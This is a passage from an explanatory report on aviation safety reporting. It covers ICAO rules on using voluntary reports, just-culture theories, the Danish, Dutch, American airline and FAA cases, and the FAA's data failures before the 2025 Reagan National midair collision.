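- States must analyse the data they collect in ways that support the development of indicators.

ICAO expects states and companies to take two to five years to learn to do this well, partly because meaningful indicators are hard to find in the available data. None of the new rules requires an indicator to be a count of voluntary reports. A state could base its indicators on radar tracks, flight recorder data or its inspectors' findings.

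If a state counts voluntary reports, the count has the same protection as the reports. Annex 19 protects "safety information" derived from them, which it defines to include processed, organised or analysed data. An authority therefore cannot avoid the limits on use by deleting the names and keeping only the total.

### Is scoring a permitted use?

Suppose one airline sends an authority 300 voluntary reports in a year about unstable approaches, in which an aircraft comes in to land too fast or too high. A rival that flies just as much sends 40. The authority could send inspectors to find out why, publish a ranking, or refuse the first airline permission to expand until its number of reports falls.

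Supporters of scoring can find considerable support in the text. Annex 19 requires states to monitor individual airlines' performance and to use collected data to develop indicators, which would be pointless if states could never act on the results. One of its notes mentions using performance monitoring to decide where to inspect first. Maintaining or improving safety is a broad purpose, and regulators have the same purpose when they decide which airlines may expand. And if the manual lets an authority revoke a licence as remedial action, a poor grade seems mild by comparison.

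The first argument against scoring is the bar on administrative proceedings against organisations. ICAO's manual describes proceedings broadly, as the steps taken to make or review a decision that affects someone's rights, privileges, legitimate interests or reasonable expectations. Refusing to let an airline expand could well fit that description. A published ranking that names airlines discloses protected information to the public, and it works only by harming reputations, which states should avoid where possible under the manual. Scoring may also defeat the stated aim of Appendix 3, which is to keep reports coming.

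The manual exempts preventive, corrective or remedial action from the bar on proceedings, so much depends on whether a bad score counts as such action. The action must be linked to a particular risk or deficiency. It is not enough for the authority to argue that scores prevent accidents by making airlines more careful, because it could defend a fine in the same way, and the manual treats purely punitive action as forbidden even though punishment may deter. The number of reports alone does not establish the link, because it also depends on how willing the pilots are to report. Inspectors could find out whether the airline has a serious problem with its approaches, and the authority could then act on their findings.

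Under these rules, an authority may calculate an indicator from voluntary reports and use it to decide where to inspect, and it may require extra training if the reports reveal a real weakness. It may not fine an airline just for having many reports, unless one of the exceptions applies. A grade that affects permissions, fees or publicity falls between these cases, and no rule in Annex 19 addresses it directly. The arguments against such a grade are stronger when the number of reports automatically determines the penalty. However, a state that disagreed with them could designate its own aviation regulator as the competent authority and let it decide.

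European law leaves the same gap. Article 15 of Regulation 376/2014 uses nearly the same phrase about maintaining or improving safety, and provides for authorities to analyse trends in the EU's central database of reports. The article's ban on attributing blame would probably rule out a grade that blamed an airline for its total. The detailed protections in Article 16 mostly concern individuals and do not cover how an authority may rate their employer. The EU also sets safety targets for air traffic services under a separate performance scheme.

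These rules are even harder to apply to scoring a regulator. Annex 19 allows a state to delegate safety functions to a regional oversight body that serves several countries, though the state remains responsible for them. Suppose the states that share such a body decided to renew its mandate only if airlines in the region reported fewer near misses. The body could argue that it is an organisation and that the decision is an administrative proceeding against it. But it did not file the reports, and Appendix 3 is meant to protect the supply of reports and the people and organisations that provide them. The states could also say that they were measuring their own aviation system, as the annex requires. The regional body would still have a reason to discourage airlines and pilots from reporting, even if all of them kept full protection from punishment.

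## Just culture, and four cases where the line moved

International and European rules both withdraw protection from gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so after a near miss someone has to decide whether the person involved made an honest mistake or did something worse. Just culture is an attempt to make that decision fair and predictable enough that people keep reporting. In aviation, the line between protected and punishable conduct has moved in both directions. Denmark strengthened protection for its air traffic controllers, while Dutch prosecutors weakened it for theirs. Several American airlines had disputes with their pilots over discipline, and the FAA protected an airline that was still breaking the rules.

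### Reason, Marx and Dekker

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, wrote the foreword to GAIN Working Group E's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by people from airlines, unions and regulators. Many organisations had adopted a "no-blame" culture in the 1990s. Reason thought this was better than punishing everybody, but that it gave managers no way to deal with employees who wilfully and repeatedly did dangerous things, or to tell culpable acts from blameless ones. He wanted organisations to begin by negotiating the line between the two. He wrote that aviation organisations that had begun to do this judged only around 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable, so most people could in principle report without fear. He offered the 10% as a general indication and gave no data for it.

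Reason's method is a series of questions, which the employer answers separately for each unsafe act:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it may be sabotage, and a matter for the police.
2. Was the person under the influence of drink or drugs, and if so, was there a medical reason?
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If so, was the procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct?
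4. Could somebody else, equally motivated, competent and qualified, have made the same error in the same circumstances? This is the substitution test, and the person's peers answer it.
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? That may call for training or counselling, even if the error was blameless.

David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, puts more weight on what the person knew about the risk. In 2001 he distinguished human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional violation. He objected to discipline based on outcomes, because people can control their intentions but not when a slip will happen or how much damage it will cause. He also thought that breaking a rule should not automatically lead to punishment, since some rules do not fit the circumstances. Under his approach, an employer punishes people who knowingly take a significant and unjustifiable risk, but not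 people who are negligent, meaning they should have seen the risk but did not.

Marx later used three categories: human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. At-risk behaviour is a choice that increases risk, made by someone who does not recognise the risk or wrongly believes it is justified. The employer consoles people who make errors, coaches those who engage in at-risk behaviour, and disciplines those who are reckless.

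Reason's questions and Marx's can lead to different answers. Suppose a mechanic tops up the oil in both engines of an airliner at night. A rule requires a colleague to check that the oil caps are tight, but she signs the form without calling one over. One cap is loose. The first officer notices oil on the engine while walking round the aircraft before departure, and the flight leaves an hour late.

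Reason would treat the loose cap and the missing check as separate acts. Leaving the cap loose is blameless if other competent mechanics agree that they could have done the same. But she skipped the check knowingly, and the rule was workable because her colleague was two minutes' walk away. Reason would therefore class the skipped check as a "possible reckless violation", for which she might face discipline. Marx would ask how she saw the risk. She had skipped the check for months without ever finding a loose cap, and had come to think of it as paperwork. He would call that at-risk behaviour and say her manager should coach her.

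The answers swap if two facts change. Suppose she was the only mechanic on duty, so nobody could do the check, and she knew that two caps of the same type had worked loose that week. Reason's questions now lead to a "system-induced violation", which is less culpable. Marx would probably call her reckless if she released the aircraft without telling anyone about the caps. Reason and a colleague later proposed a foresight test, which she might also fail. The test is whether she knowingly did something that an average mechanic would recognise as likely to lead to a dangerous error.

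The mechanic cannot be sure, before she reports, how her employer will answer any of these questions, because whether a rule was "workable" or a risk "unjustifiable" is open to argument. Sidney Dekker, a researcher on accidents and human error, bases his objection on this uncertainty. His book *Just Culture* (2007) argues that negligence and recklessness are judgements somebody makes afterwards, not properties of an act that an investigator can simply find. Who draws the line, how well that person understands the work, and what that person stands to gain therefore matter more than where the line lies. For example, a mechanic might trust other mechanics applying a vague rule more than a prosecutor applying a precise one.

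Dekker's argument has limits. Almost anyone would condemn a mechanic who came to work drunk, and an agreed definition restrains whoever applies it. But research on hindsight partly supports him. During a Dutch debate about protecting reporters, the psychologist Hudson explained in *Drawing the Line* that people who know how an event ended overestimate how easily those involved could have foreseen it. The substitution test works properly only if the substitutes hear the story up to the act and do not know what came next. That is hard to arrange when everyone in the hangar has heard about the oil.

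Hudson proposed that a joint body should decide, with the aviation industry and the prosecution service equally represented. It would list unacceptable behaviours in advance, when nobody knew the outcome, and revise the list as reports came in.

### Denmark's 2001 law

Under Denmark's old reporting system, pilots who filed reports had no protection from prosecution, and the press could obtain the reports on request. In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association described on prime-time television what was stopping his members from reporting. A parliamentary committee asked the association to explain, and parliament changed the law. The new system began in August 2001, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an ICAO conference.

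Danish law now makes it an offence for controllers, pilots and certain others not to report. In return, nobody may prosecute or discipline them on the basis of a report made within 72 hours. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, or negligence due to drink or drugs. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* notes that breaching the reporter's confidentiality is also an offence. Parliament set these limits itself, which left prosecutors and managers with little to decide.

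Naviair, which provides Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, about 65 times the 15 it received the year before, according to figures GAIN Working Group E took from Naviair. But reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose only about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. It seems that all 15 of the earlier reports concerned losses of separation, and that more than 900 of the new ones described events that controllers had hardly ever reported.

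The Danish aviation authority's figures show a less dramatic rise but cover a larger system. Reports of problems in flight operations, which pilots could already file, rose by more than 75%. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Air traffic control accounted for about 24% of them, or roughly 870, which is broadly consistent with Naviair's total.

Protection was only one of the changes. Reporting became compulsory at the same time, so a cautious controller had good reason to report even a trivial event. Naviair's managers wrote to every controller, and its investigators held briefings. Controllers could file from any computer, and a new department of six investigators and recording specialists told controllers what had come of their reports. It is impossible to tell from the totals how much each change contributed. The worries that controllers raised at the briefings were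 about confidentiality and punishment, which is some evidence that protection mattered.

The data are also limited. Naviair's figures cover one year on either side of the law, and both sets of figures come from organisations with an interest in the system's success. Neither includes an independent count of losses of separation, such as one from radar. Still, Danish controllers are unlikely to have made three times as many mistakes in the year the law changed, so most of the increase probably came from their reporting a larger share of incidents.

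Many of the reports described situations in which an aircraft or vehicle might have entered a runway without permission, so the authority and the companies involved concentrated on that problem. The law also requires the authority to publish statistics twice a year, without identifying details. Grading Danish air traffic control on those totals would have given it a far worse mark in the year after the reform than in the year before.

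### The prosecution over Schiphol

On 10 December 1998, a trainee controller at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport cleared a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 to take off while a truck was towing a Boeing 747 across the same runway. Nobody in the tower could see the tow in the fog. The Delta pilots spotted the 747 and stopped in time.

The case summary *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* describes what had gone wrong in the tower. An assistant controller had misunderstood where the tow was and had no ground radar screen to check. The buttons for the stop lights at the crossing were on a new panel with ambiguous labels. The trainee's coach was also working as the supervisor. LVNL, which employed the controllers, investigated the near miss and made 23 recommendations, all about matters such as equipment, staffing, coaching and communication.

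LVNL gave its report to the aviation police, among others. In October 2000 prosecutors decided to charge the trainee, the coach and the assistant individually, under an article that forbids anyone to control air traffic in a way that endangers, or could endanger, people or property. That wording can cover almost any near miss, even one caused by an honest error. A judge acquitted the assistant in 2001 and fined the other two about $450. In November 2002 an appeal court found that all three had broken the law but imposed no penalty.

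LVNL thought it should have been the defendant, because it had trained the controllers and installed the buttons. At an event covered in the Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024), LVNL's safety manager, Job Brüggen, recalled that controllers refused to report serious incidents, saying, "I'm not stupid, I'm not going to write myself a ticket." Astrid Nienhuis, who had prosecuted the case, argued that a criminal response was necessary because LVNL had been trying to keep the police and the courts out. She considered the case a solid start for just culture.

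Several accounts say that reporting halved, but they differ on what halved and when. The trade news service FlightGlobal writes that controllers' reports halved after the prosecution began in 2000. The journalist Moxon also gives 50%, and quotes LVNL's head as saying that the organisation was still suffering. According to the prosecution service, the number of serious incidents that LVNL reported about itself roughly halved. LVNL (2024), in a submission on good practice, writes that safety reports "tumbled" after the convictions in 2002. The figure probably comes from LVNL in each case. LVNL wanted legal protection for its staff, and notes that the fall helped it show the government and the European Commission the harm.

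The best independent check comes from the Dutch national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer (2004). People at LVNL told its auditors that controllers were leaving some events out of their shift reports, although LVNL's rules required them to include everything. The auditors also charted LVNL's safety reports per 10,000 flight movements from January 2000 to October 2003. The rate dipped in autumn 2000, and the auditors thought the start of the prosecution might explain this. LVNL told them that reports had been rising again since February or March 2003.

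This timing fits the prosecution better than the convictions. If the appeal court's ruling in November 2002 made reporting collapse, the collapse lasted three or four months. Reports also kept coming in during the case. LVNL recorded 144 safety events in June 2002 and as many as 190 in some other months that year. However, LVNL did not record who sent each report, so controllers may have reported less while pilots and other outsiders kept sending reports.

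The auditors found three causes of under-reporting but could not say how much each contributed. First, controllers readily reported faults in procedures or in the organisation but mostly kept quiet about their own shortcomings, which seemed to be a permanent habit. Second, their support for incident investigations was declining. The third cause was the trial, which the auditors thought had plausibly weakened that support too, since they found nothing wrong with how LVNL had set up its investigations. They were also cautious about why reporting recovered. LVNL credited its efforts to tell staff about new plans to protect them, but growing traffic might also have produced more conflicts between aircraft to report.

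A comparison with other countries gives the Dutch explanation some support. Erik Merckx of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told FlightGlobal that there had been no such fall across Europe. *What Is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009), a master's thesis that Dekker supervised, adds evidence on motives. Houtman had worked for the Dutch aviation police for some 20 years before moving to LVNL. From 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires, he concluded that more forceful use of criminal law was associated with less willingness to report in some fields. Interviews cannot establish that reports fell by half, though they can explain why a controller might stop reporting.

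The Dutch authorities then changed both where the line is drawn and who draws it. Prosecutors do not, in principle, pursue unintentional and non-negligent violations that they know about only from a mandatory report. They also need a judge's permission to demand data from a company's internal safety investigation after such a report. Four times a year they meet the industry to discuss real cases, including borderline ones. After a serious event, LVNL tells the prosecutor directly and passes on its conclusions later. LVNL says this has led to an excellent reporting culture and that commercial aviation has had no prosecutions for more than ten years, but it gives no reporting figures for the period.

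Prosecutors still act on some near misses in private flying. The Public Prosecution Service describes a pilot who flew straight towards a gliding field and had to swerve to avoid a glider. The people in the glider told the police, and the pilot agreed to pay a settlement of 1,000 euros. The service says that reporting an event openly and trying to learn from it counts in a person's favour, and that failing to do so may be a reason to prosecute.

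### American pilots leave their reporting programmes

In the United States, many pilots can report mistakes to their own airline through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the pilots' union decides whether to accept each report, and acceptance limits the punishment that can follow. Unlike the reports pilots send to NASA, these go to their employer, so the pilots also need protection from their own managers. The parties have to renew each programme every two years, and the union or the airline can decline to do so.

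Four pilot reporting programmes lapsed between 2006 and 2008, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009). Delta's ended in November 2006, and those at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways followed in late 2008. American's had run for 14 years and been a model for other airlines. According to NBC DFW, American's pilots' union accused the company of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent mistakes, and refused to accept "any process that labels our pilots as reckless".

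The company had offered to stop disciplining pilots for anything short of recklessness and to set up teams to review every event, according to the press report *Much-lauded American Airlines safety program likely ends next month*. The two sides seem to have been close on where the line should lie, but the union did not trust the company to say who had crossed it. In USA Today's *Three airlines drop self-reporting safety program* (2008), the union's safety chief blamed the breakdown on a lack of trust, while American's flight safety manager said the company wanted to renew the programme. The dispute is closer to Dekker's argument than to a disagreement between Reason and Marx.

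Discipline may not have been the whole reason. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008) noted that American's programme ended during contract negotiations. In pay talks, a union can gain leverage by withdrawing from something the company values, and a company can hope that its pilots will miss the protection. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) welcomed the programme's return in March 2009, about five months after it lapsed. Delta agreed in January 2009 to bring back its own programme in a revised form, modelled on one at Northwest, with which it had just merged.

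Of the four cases, this one has the weakest evidence about reporting, because there are no good counts from before, during and after the lapses. The number of accepted ASAP reports must have dropped to zero at each airline, but only because there was no programme to accept them. American promised a confidential hotline as a replacement, and pilots could still report to NASA and claim its waiver. Some pilots may have stopped reporting, and others may have reported elsewhere. The lapses show that a reporting programme can end because one party stops trusting another to apply the rules, even if no one repeals a law or prosecutes a pilot.

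### Southwest Airlines and the FAA

The FAA also runs a voluntary disclosure programme for companies. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports its own violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and fixes the cause.

In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for fatigue cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline accepted the disclosure, and Southwest kept flying aircraft it had not yet inspected. A year later the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine. It alleged that the 46 aircraft had made 1,451 flights in the nine days after Southwest discovered the problem. Inspections found cracks in six of the aircraft.

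FAA inspectors' complaints about the airline's treatment led a committee of the House of Representatives to investigate. According to *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson and McCabe, 2008), the committee held hearings on 3 and 4 April 2008. By then the allegations covered at least 117 Southwest aircraft and included complicity by the FAA.

Just culture does not require this much leniency. The missed inspections and the later flights were separate acts, like the mechanic's loose cap and missing check. Whoever lost track of the inspections may have made an honest mistake, and the disclosure programme exists to get such mistakes reported. But Southwest operated the later flights after it had discovered the problem. Reason would ask whether the inspection rule was workable, and Marx would ask whether the airline had knowingly taken an unjustifiable risk, but neither would excuse the flights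 just because somebody had already filed a disclosure.

In May 2008, Secretary of Transportation Mary Peters appointed five outsiders to examine the FAA's safety culture and its approach to managing safety. Their report, *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues, 2008), appeared that September. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Secretary of Transportation Mary E. Peters Announces New Steps to Improve* credited the FAA's basic approach with unprecedented results and stated that the panel supported it. The panel also made 13 recommendations, which Peters directed the FAA to carry out.

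NATA's *Independent Report Released On FAA's Approach To Safety* (2008), a summary by an aviation trade association, quotes the panel's finding of a "remarkable degree of variation in regulatory ideologies" among the FAA's field staff, which the panel warned could lead to mistaken decisions. If inspectors disagree about how far to trust airlines, one may accept a disclosure that another would reject, so an airline's chance of a fine depends partly on which inspector oversees it. Dekker's question about who draws the line therefore also applies within a regulator.

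The Southwest affair may reflect one office's relationship with one airline more than a fault in the disclosure programme. The panel's finding about field staff fits either explanation. Much of the early evidence consisted of whistleblowers' allegations, although Southwest later settled with the FAA for $7.5 million. No good figures show whether other airlines disclosed fewer violations after the Southwest case. The proposed fine could have deterred them from disclosing, but it could also have reassured those that grounded their aircraft promptly, since the FAA was objecting to flights that continued after the violation was discovered.

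A count of disclosures would not have revealed the problem, because Southwest's disclosure would have counted the same as one from an airline that had grounded its aircraft that evening. To tell them apart, an inspector had to find out whether the aircraft were still flying.

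## Counting controllers' errors at the US Federal Aviation Administration

The FAA regulates pilots and airlines, but it also employs most of the country's air traffic controllers, so the controllers' errors it counts are mostly those of its own staff. For decades it relied on counts of operational errors, in which a controller lets aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Near a large airport, that usually means less than three nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet vertically. Almost all of these errors harm nobody, but in 2005 the Transportation Department's inspector general, Mead, called them "critical indicators" of the system's safety. By then the count mattered to controllers, their facilities and the FAA's reputation.

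### Who suffered when the count rose

When two aircraft appear to have come too close, someone has to decide whether they did and who caused it. If a controller clears an airliner to descend to 9,000 feet, forgetting that another is already flying there, it is an operational error. If the controller said 10,000 feet and the pilot descended to 9,000 anyway, it is a pilot deviation, which the FAA counts separately. If a closer look at the radar shows that the aircraft kept the required distance, it is a non-event and goes into neither count. Managers at the facility could make this decision, although it affected their own record.

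Until July 2009, reports of operational errors included the controller's name. AIN's *FAA changes controller error reporting* (2009) describes how the FAA removed the name to encourage reporting, though the facility still knew who was involved and could order more training.

The FAA's auditors judged the agency itself by the total number of errors. In *Actions to Reduce Operational Errors and Deviations Have Not Been Effective*, Stefani (2000) told the FAA that its efforts had failed, citing a 51% rise in errors, from 764 in fiscal 1996 to 1,154 in fiscal 2000. Stefani also acknowledged that the true extent of the risk was unknown.

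The FAA also had goals for runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. According to GAO, Congress's auditing office, the FAA met its interim goals for the total number of incursions in 2009 and 2010. But the rate at airports with control towers rose from 11 per million takeoffs and landings in fiscal 2004 to 18 in fiscal 2010.

### Errors that nobody recorded

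In 1983 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tried to find out how many errors the count was missing. Controllers told its investigators that a considerable percentage went unreported. The investigators then compared the FAA's files with the aircraft tracks and conflict alerts stored in radar computers, and found several cases in which aircraft had come too close but nobody had reported or investigated it. The board complained that the FAA therefore could not accurately measure the performance of newly trained controllers, many of whom had replaced the strikers dismissed in 1981.

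The NTSB did not estimate what share of errors went unreported, and several cases are too few to base an estimate on. But its method supplied the kind of independent record that Campbell found missing for police clearance rates, because radar stores tracks regardless of the controller's wishes.

The FAA later installed automatic error detection in its en-route centres, which handle aircraft cruising between airports. Controllers there could no longer assume that an unreported error would go unnoticed. Approach facilities, which guide aircraft climbing away from airports and descending towards them, got an equivalent system much later. AIN's *DOT Report* (2013) dates that system, the Traffic Analysis and Review Program (TARP), to around 2010. Until then, the error count at an approach facility depended largely on what its staff chose to record.

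### Dallas-Fort Worth

Anne Whiteman had been an air traffic controller at Dallas-Fort Worth for 18 years when she alleged that controllers and managers at its approach facility routinely covered up serious operational errors. She took her complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblowers' disclosures, and the Transportation Department's inspector general investigated. In June 2005 the Office of Special Counsel told the president and Congress that the investigation had confirmed a systematic cover-up lasting seven years.

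The FAA promised changes but did not carry them out properly, as it later admitted to FlightGlobal. In July 2007 the Special Counsel sent the Department of Transportation (DOT) new allegations about the same facility. In *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008), the DOT Office of Inspector General substantiated complaints of underreporting there for the second time in three years.

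This time managers had mostly put events in the wrong category. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they misclassified 62 events, which AVweb breaks down into 52 operational errors and 10 less serious lapses called operational deviations. According to a later audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, managers had recorded 39 of the events as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events. The 39 were therefore recorded against pilots, whom the FAA can penalise, instead of controllers.

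The inspector general's summary of the 2008 investigation described "at a minimum, the appearance of cover-up". The later audit called the misclassification intentional. According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, the motive was to record fewer errors by controllers.

The 52 hidden errors come to about 30 a year, when the FAA was recording nearly 1,400 a year nationally. Adding them would have raised the national total by about 2%, so nobody watching that total would have noticed they were missing. The FAA's regional and headquarters checks did not catch the practice either. Whistleblowers exposed it both times, and nobody knows how many facilities without a whistleblower were doing the same.

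The FAA removed the facility's manager and assistant manager and promised to install TARP faster. The removals punished concealment, which is what a reporting system should punish if it punishes anyone. But automatic detection would have solved only part of the problem at Dallas, because someone would still have had to decide whether the controller was to blame when two aircraft came too close together.

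### A protected programme and a sudden rise

In 2008 the FAA began introducing the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), a voluntary reporting programme for controllers modelled on the airlines' programmes for pilots. As in those programmes, a committee decides whether to accept each report, and the FAA cannot base discipline on an accepted report.

Rosenkrans (2012), in *Partners and Programs*, found that the FAA's programme produced far more voluntary reports than controllers had filed before. Officials at NASA's reporting system, which had been processing copies of the reports since November 2009, thought they had also become more candid and detailed. These officials are useful witnesses because NASA had little stake in how the programme looked, though their judgement of candour was subjective.

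Recorded operational errors then rose 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal 2010 (Guzzetti 2012, *Report on FAA's Air Traffic Safety Action Program*). The annual total had stayed between 1,234 and 1,391 from fiscal 2006 to 2009. The FAA said the increase was mostly due to better reporting, including through ATSAP.

The timing supports the FAA's explanation. Within about two years, the agency had introduced ATSAP, taken controllers' names off error reports, extended the deadline for reporting an incident from four hours to the end of the next business day, and begun installing TARP. The total then barely changed, reaching 1,895 in fiscal 2011. That pattern fits a one-off change in how the FAA recorded errors better than a decline in performance, which would have required controllers to become much worse in a single year and then stop getting worse.

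Better recording could explain the whole rise from 2009 to 2010 only if the FAA had recorded 65% or less of errors in 2009. If it had recorded more than that, some of the rise must have been real, even if it recorded every error in 2010. The 1983 investigation and the Dallas cases make a share below 65% plausible, but nobody had measured it.

The inspector general's office did not accept that reporting explained the whole rise in recorded errors. The en-route centres offer the best test, because computers there had been detecting errors for years before ATSAP. Recorded errors rose in those centres too, which suggests that controllers were making more of them. This evidence is not conclusive, because managers under less pressure may have become more willing to classify a detected event as an error.

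Nobody settled the dispute, and in 2012 the FAA stopped using the term "operational error", which made later totals hard to compare with earlier ones. As in Denmark, grading the FAA on the count would have penalised it just when it was doing the most to get errors reported. A decade earlier, the inspector general's office had treated a rise of almost the same size as proof of failure.

A second dispute was about what the FAA did with the reports. In July 2012 the inspector general's office concluded that the FAA was not using ATSAP data effectively to improve safety, according to Claims Journal (2012). The controllers' union, NATCA, replied in *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety* that the programme had increased the rate at which the FAA resolved safety problems, and that much of the data might otherwise have remained unknown. AIN noted in 2013 that the FAA had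 also not yet published any results from TARP, although it had originally planned to identify corrective actions publicly.

### What the FAA knew about Reagan National

The army helicopter that collided with a regional jet near Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025 was flying down the Potomac on Route 4, a published route that passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the eastern shore at the route's ceiling of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glidepath, and less if it strayed towards the middle of the river.

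The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the accident, goes through the data that existed beforehand. In addition to the pilots' 85 reports to their airlines, the investigators found these records of encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport:

| Source | Who or what supplied it | What it contained | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATSAP | Controllers, voluntarily | 26 reports, 2011 to 2023 | The FAA and a shared analysis programme |
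| Mandatory occurrence reports | Controllers | 90 reports, 2013 to 2024 | The FAA and the shared programme |
| NASA's reporting system | Anyone in aviation, voluntarily | 33 reports, 1988 to 2024 | The public |
| Radar data from the shared programme | Automatic tracking | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | The FAA and the shared programme |
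| Radar data used mainly to study traffic flow | Automatic tracking | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet, 2018 to early 2025 | The FAA |
| Army near-miss reports | Army staff, voluntarily | None | The army |

According to the final report, the figure of 15,214 is a radar count and does not show whether pilots were safely keeping each other in sight. In March 2025, however, FlightGlobal (2025) quoted Homendy, the NTSB's chair, describing the data as coming from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time. Pilots and controllers filed far fewer reports, but in them they explained what was going wrong. They described helicopters above their permitted altitude, a single controller handling both helicopters and airplanes, and evasive manoeuvres on the approach to runway 33. In April 2024 an airline pilot told NASA about a helicopter some 300 feet below his aircraft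 that controllers had not mentioned, and suggested better separation along the river.

The 500-foot figure is the most informative because the FAA defines a near midair collision as an incident in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and could collide, or in which a pilot reports a collision hazard. Its database of near midair collisions listed only 30 in the area from 1987 to March 2021, after which the FAA stopped updating it because of a software change. Some of the encounters on radar may have involved no real danger, but the FAA's reviewers had also classified none of its automatic alerts as near midair collisions.

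### Why the data led to nothing

Reagan National looked fairly safe on at least one standard measure, but that measure missed the last part of the approach, where the collision happened. It counts the commands to climb or descend that a system on airliners gives pilots when a collision threatens. The system does not issue these commands to an aircraft descending below 900 feet. Near Reagan National it issued 13.9 per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, which put the airport 114th of 257. The FAA's wider monitoring did not single out the airport either, because it did not separate helicopters from other traffic.

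The FAA could have used radar data to fill the gap but did not. After the accident, analysts examined 523 helicopter flights over the stretch of Route 4 where it happened and found that 260 had gone above the altitude limit at least once, which the FAA had not been tracking. According to Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the agency also had no standard definition of a close encounter, and the first estimates it gave investigators conflicted with later ones. In 2022 it had begun a new process for combining individual encounters to find recurring risks, but it suspended the process after three months for revision and had still not introduced it nationally when the NTSB finished its report.

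Some people who could have changed their behaviour never heard about the encounters. A shared programme matched controllers' reports with airline pilots' accounts of the same event, but the army and civilian helicopter operators around Washington did not take part. Many of these operators did not know that their helicopters had set off collision warnings in airliners. One changed its procedures after investigators told it about them. Reports can lose much of their value if the people handling them protect the reporter's identity but never tell the other crew what happened.

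The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. The pilots' 85 reports were about one in 190 of the 16,116 that mentioned the airport. The airline whose jet crashed and the pilots' and controllers' unions had also failed to spot a heightened risk of collision in the data they saw.

That defence does not apply to the controllers' own warnings. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, in the same area as the later collision, controllers at the airport's tower formed a working group on helicopters. They proposed moving or eliminating the section of Route 4 beside the airport, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that senior management did not explain why it was not adopted. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" only for movements on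 the ground.

ATSAP limits what the FAA may do to a controller who reports, but it does not require the FAA to move a route. Its review committees can ask the responsible office for information or corrective action. The controllers near Reagan National had already identified the danger and proposed a remedy, but nobody had to adopt it or justify a refusal. Protected reports do no good when nobody has to act on them. Six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the disputed section of Route 4 from its charts.

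Requiring reviews in writing is not enough either. An FAA order already required annual reviews of helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of any for the Washington chart.

### Looking bad

The FAA may have no record of some events near Reagan National, even with ATSAP in place. A quality control specialist who worked at the tower from 2018 to January 2022 told the NTSB that losses of separation were common and largely unreported. She said that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad", and that she had suffered retaliation for raising concerns. Other staff told investigators that they feared retaliation, and some would speak only because they had retired or were about to. The tower's operations manager, however, described its safety culture before the accident as "robust".

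The account comes from one specialist and does not show how many reports were missing. Still, the motive she described resembles the one the Special Counsel found at Dallas more than a decade earlier. ATSAP protects controllers from discipline but does not address a manager's worry about the facility's reputation.

### The NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, which sets out the probable cause and all 50 new recommendations, lists the FAA's failure to review available data and act on earlier proposals among the causes. Besides an objective definition and a public database of close encounters, the board asked for several changes to how aviation handles near misses:

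- The FAA should promptly notify everyone involved in a near midair collision or a collision warning.
- It should make sure that the required annual reviews of helicopter routes take place.
- The inspector general should audit how the FAA's air traffic facilities manage safety and share data, and publish the results.
- An independent panel should review the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic organisation.
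- The army should find out what stops its helicopter pilots from using its reporting systems.

A public database would let outsiders see a dangerous route without waiting for a whistleblower. It would also make airports easy to rank, although a facility would find it harder to suppress a count from radar than one that depends on its own staff. The annual reviews do more to ensure action, because they require someone to look at each route by a set date.

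The FAA has since admitted that it failed to act on warnings, according to Insurance Journal's *FAA Admits Failure to Act on Warnings Before Jet-Copter Collision* (2026). In March 2026, the FAA stopped letting pilots at major airports rely on sight alone to keep airplanes and helicopters apart. It cited two recent incidents, including a near miss between an American Airlines flight and a police helicopter near San Antonio. A bill that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in April has sections on close encounters, notification and data analysis. The inspector general planned to begin the audit by September, according to The Air Current.

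The NTSB cannot compel the FAA to adopt its recommendations. In July 2026, six months after the board issued 50 recommendations, its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, insisted that all of them must be implemented (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

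## Injury targets at Network Rail

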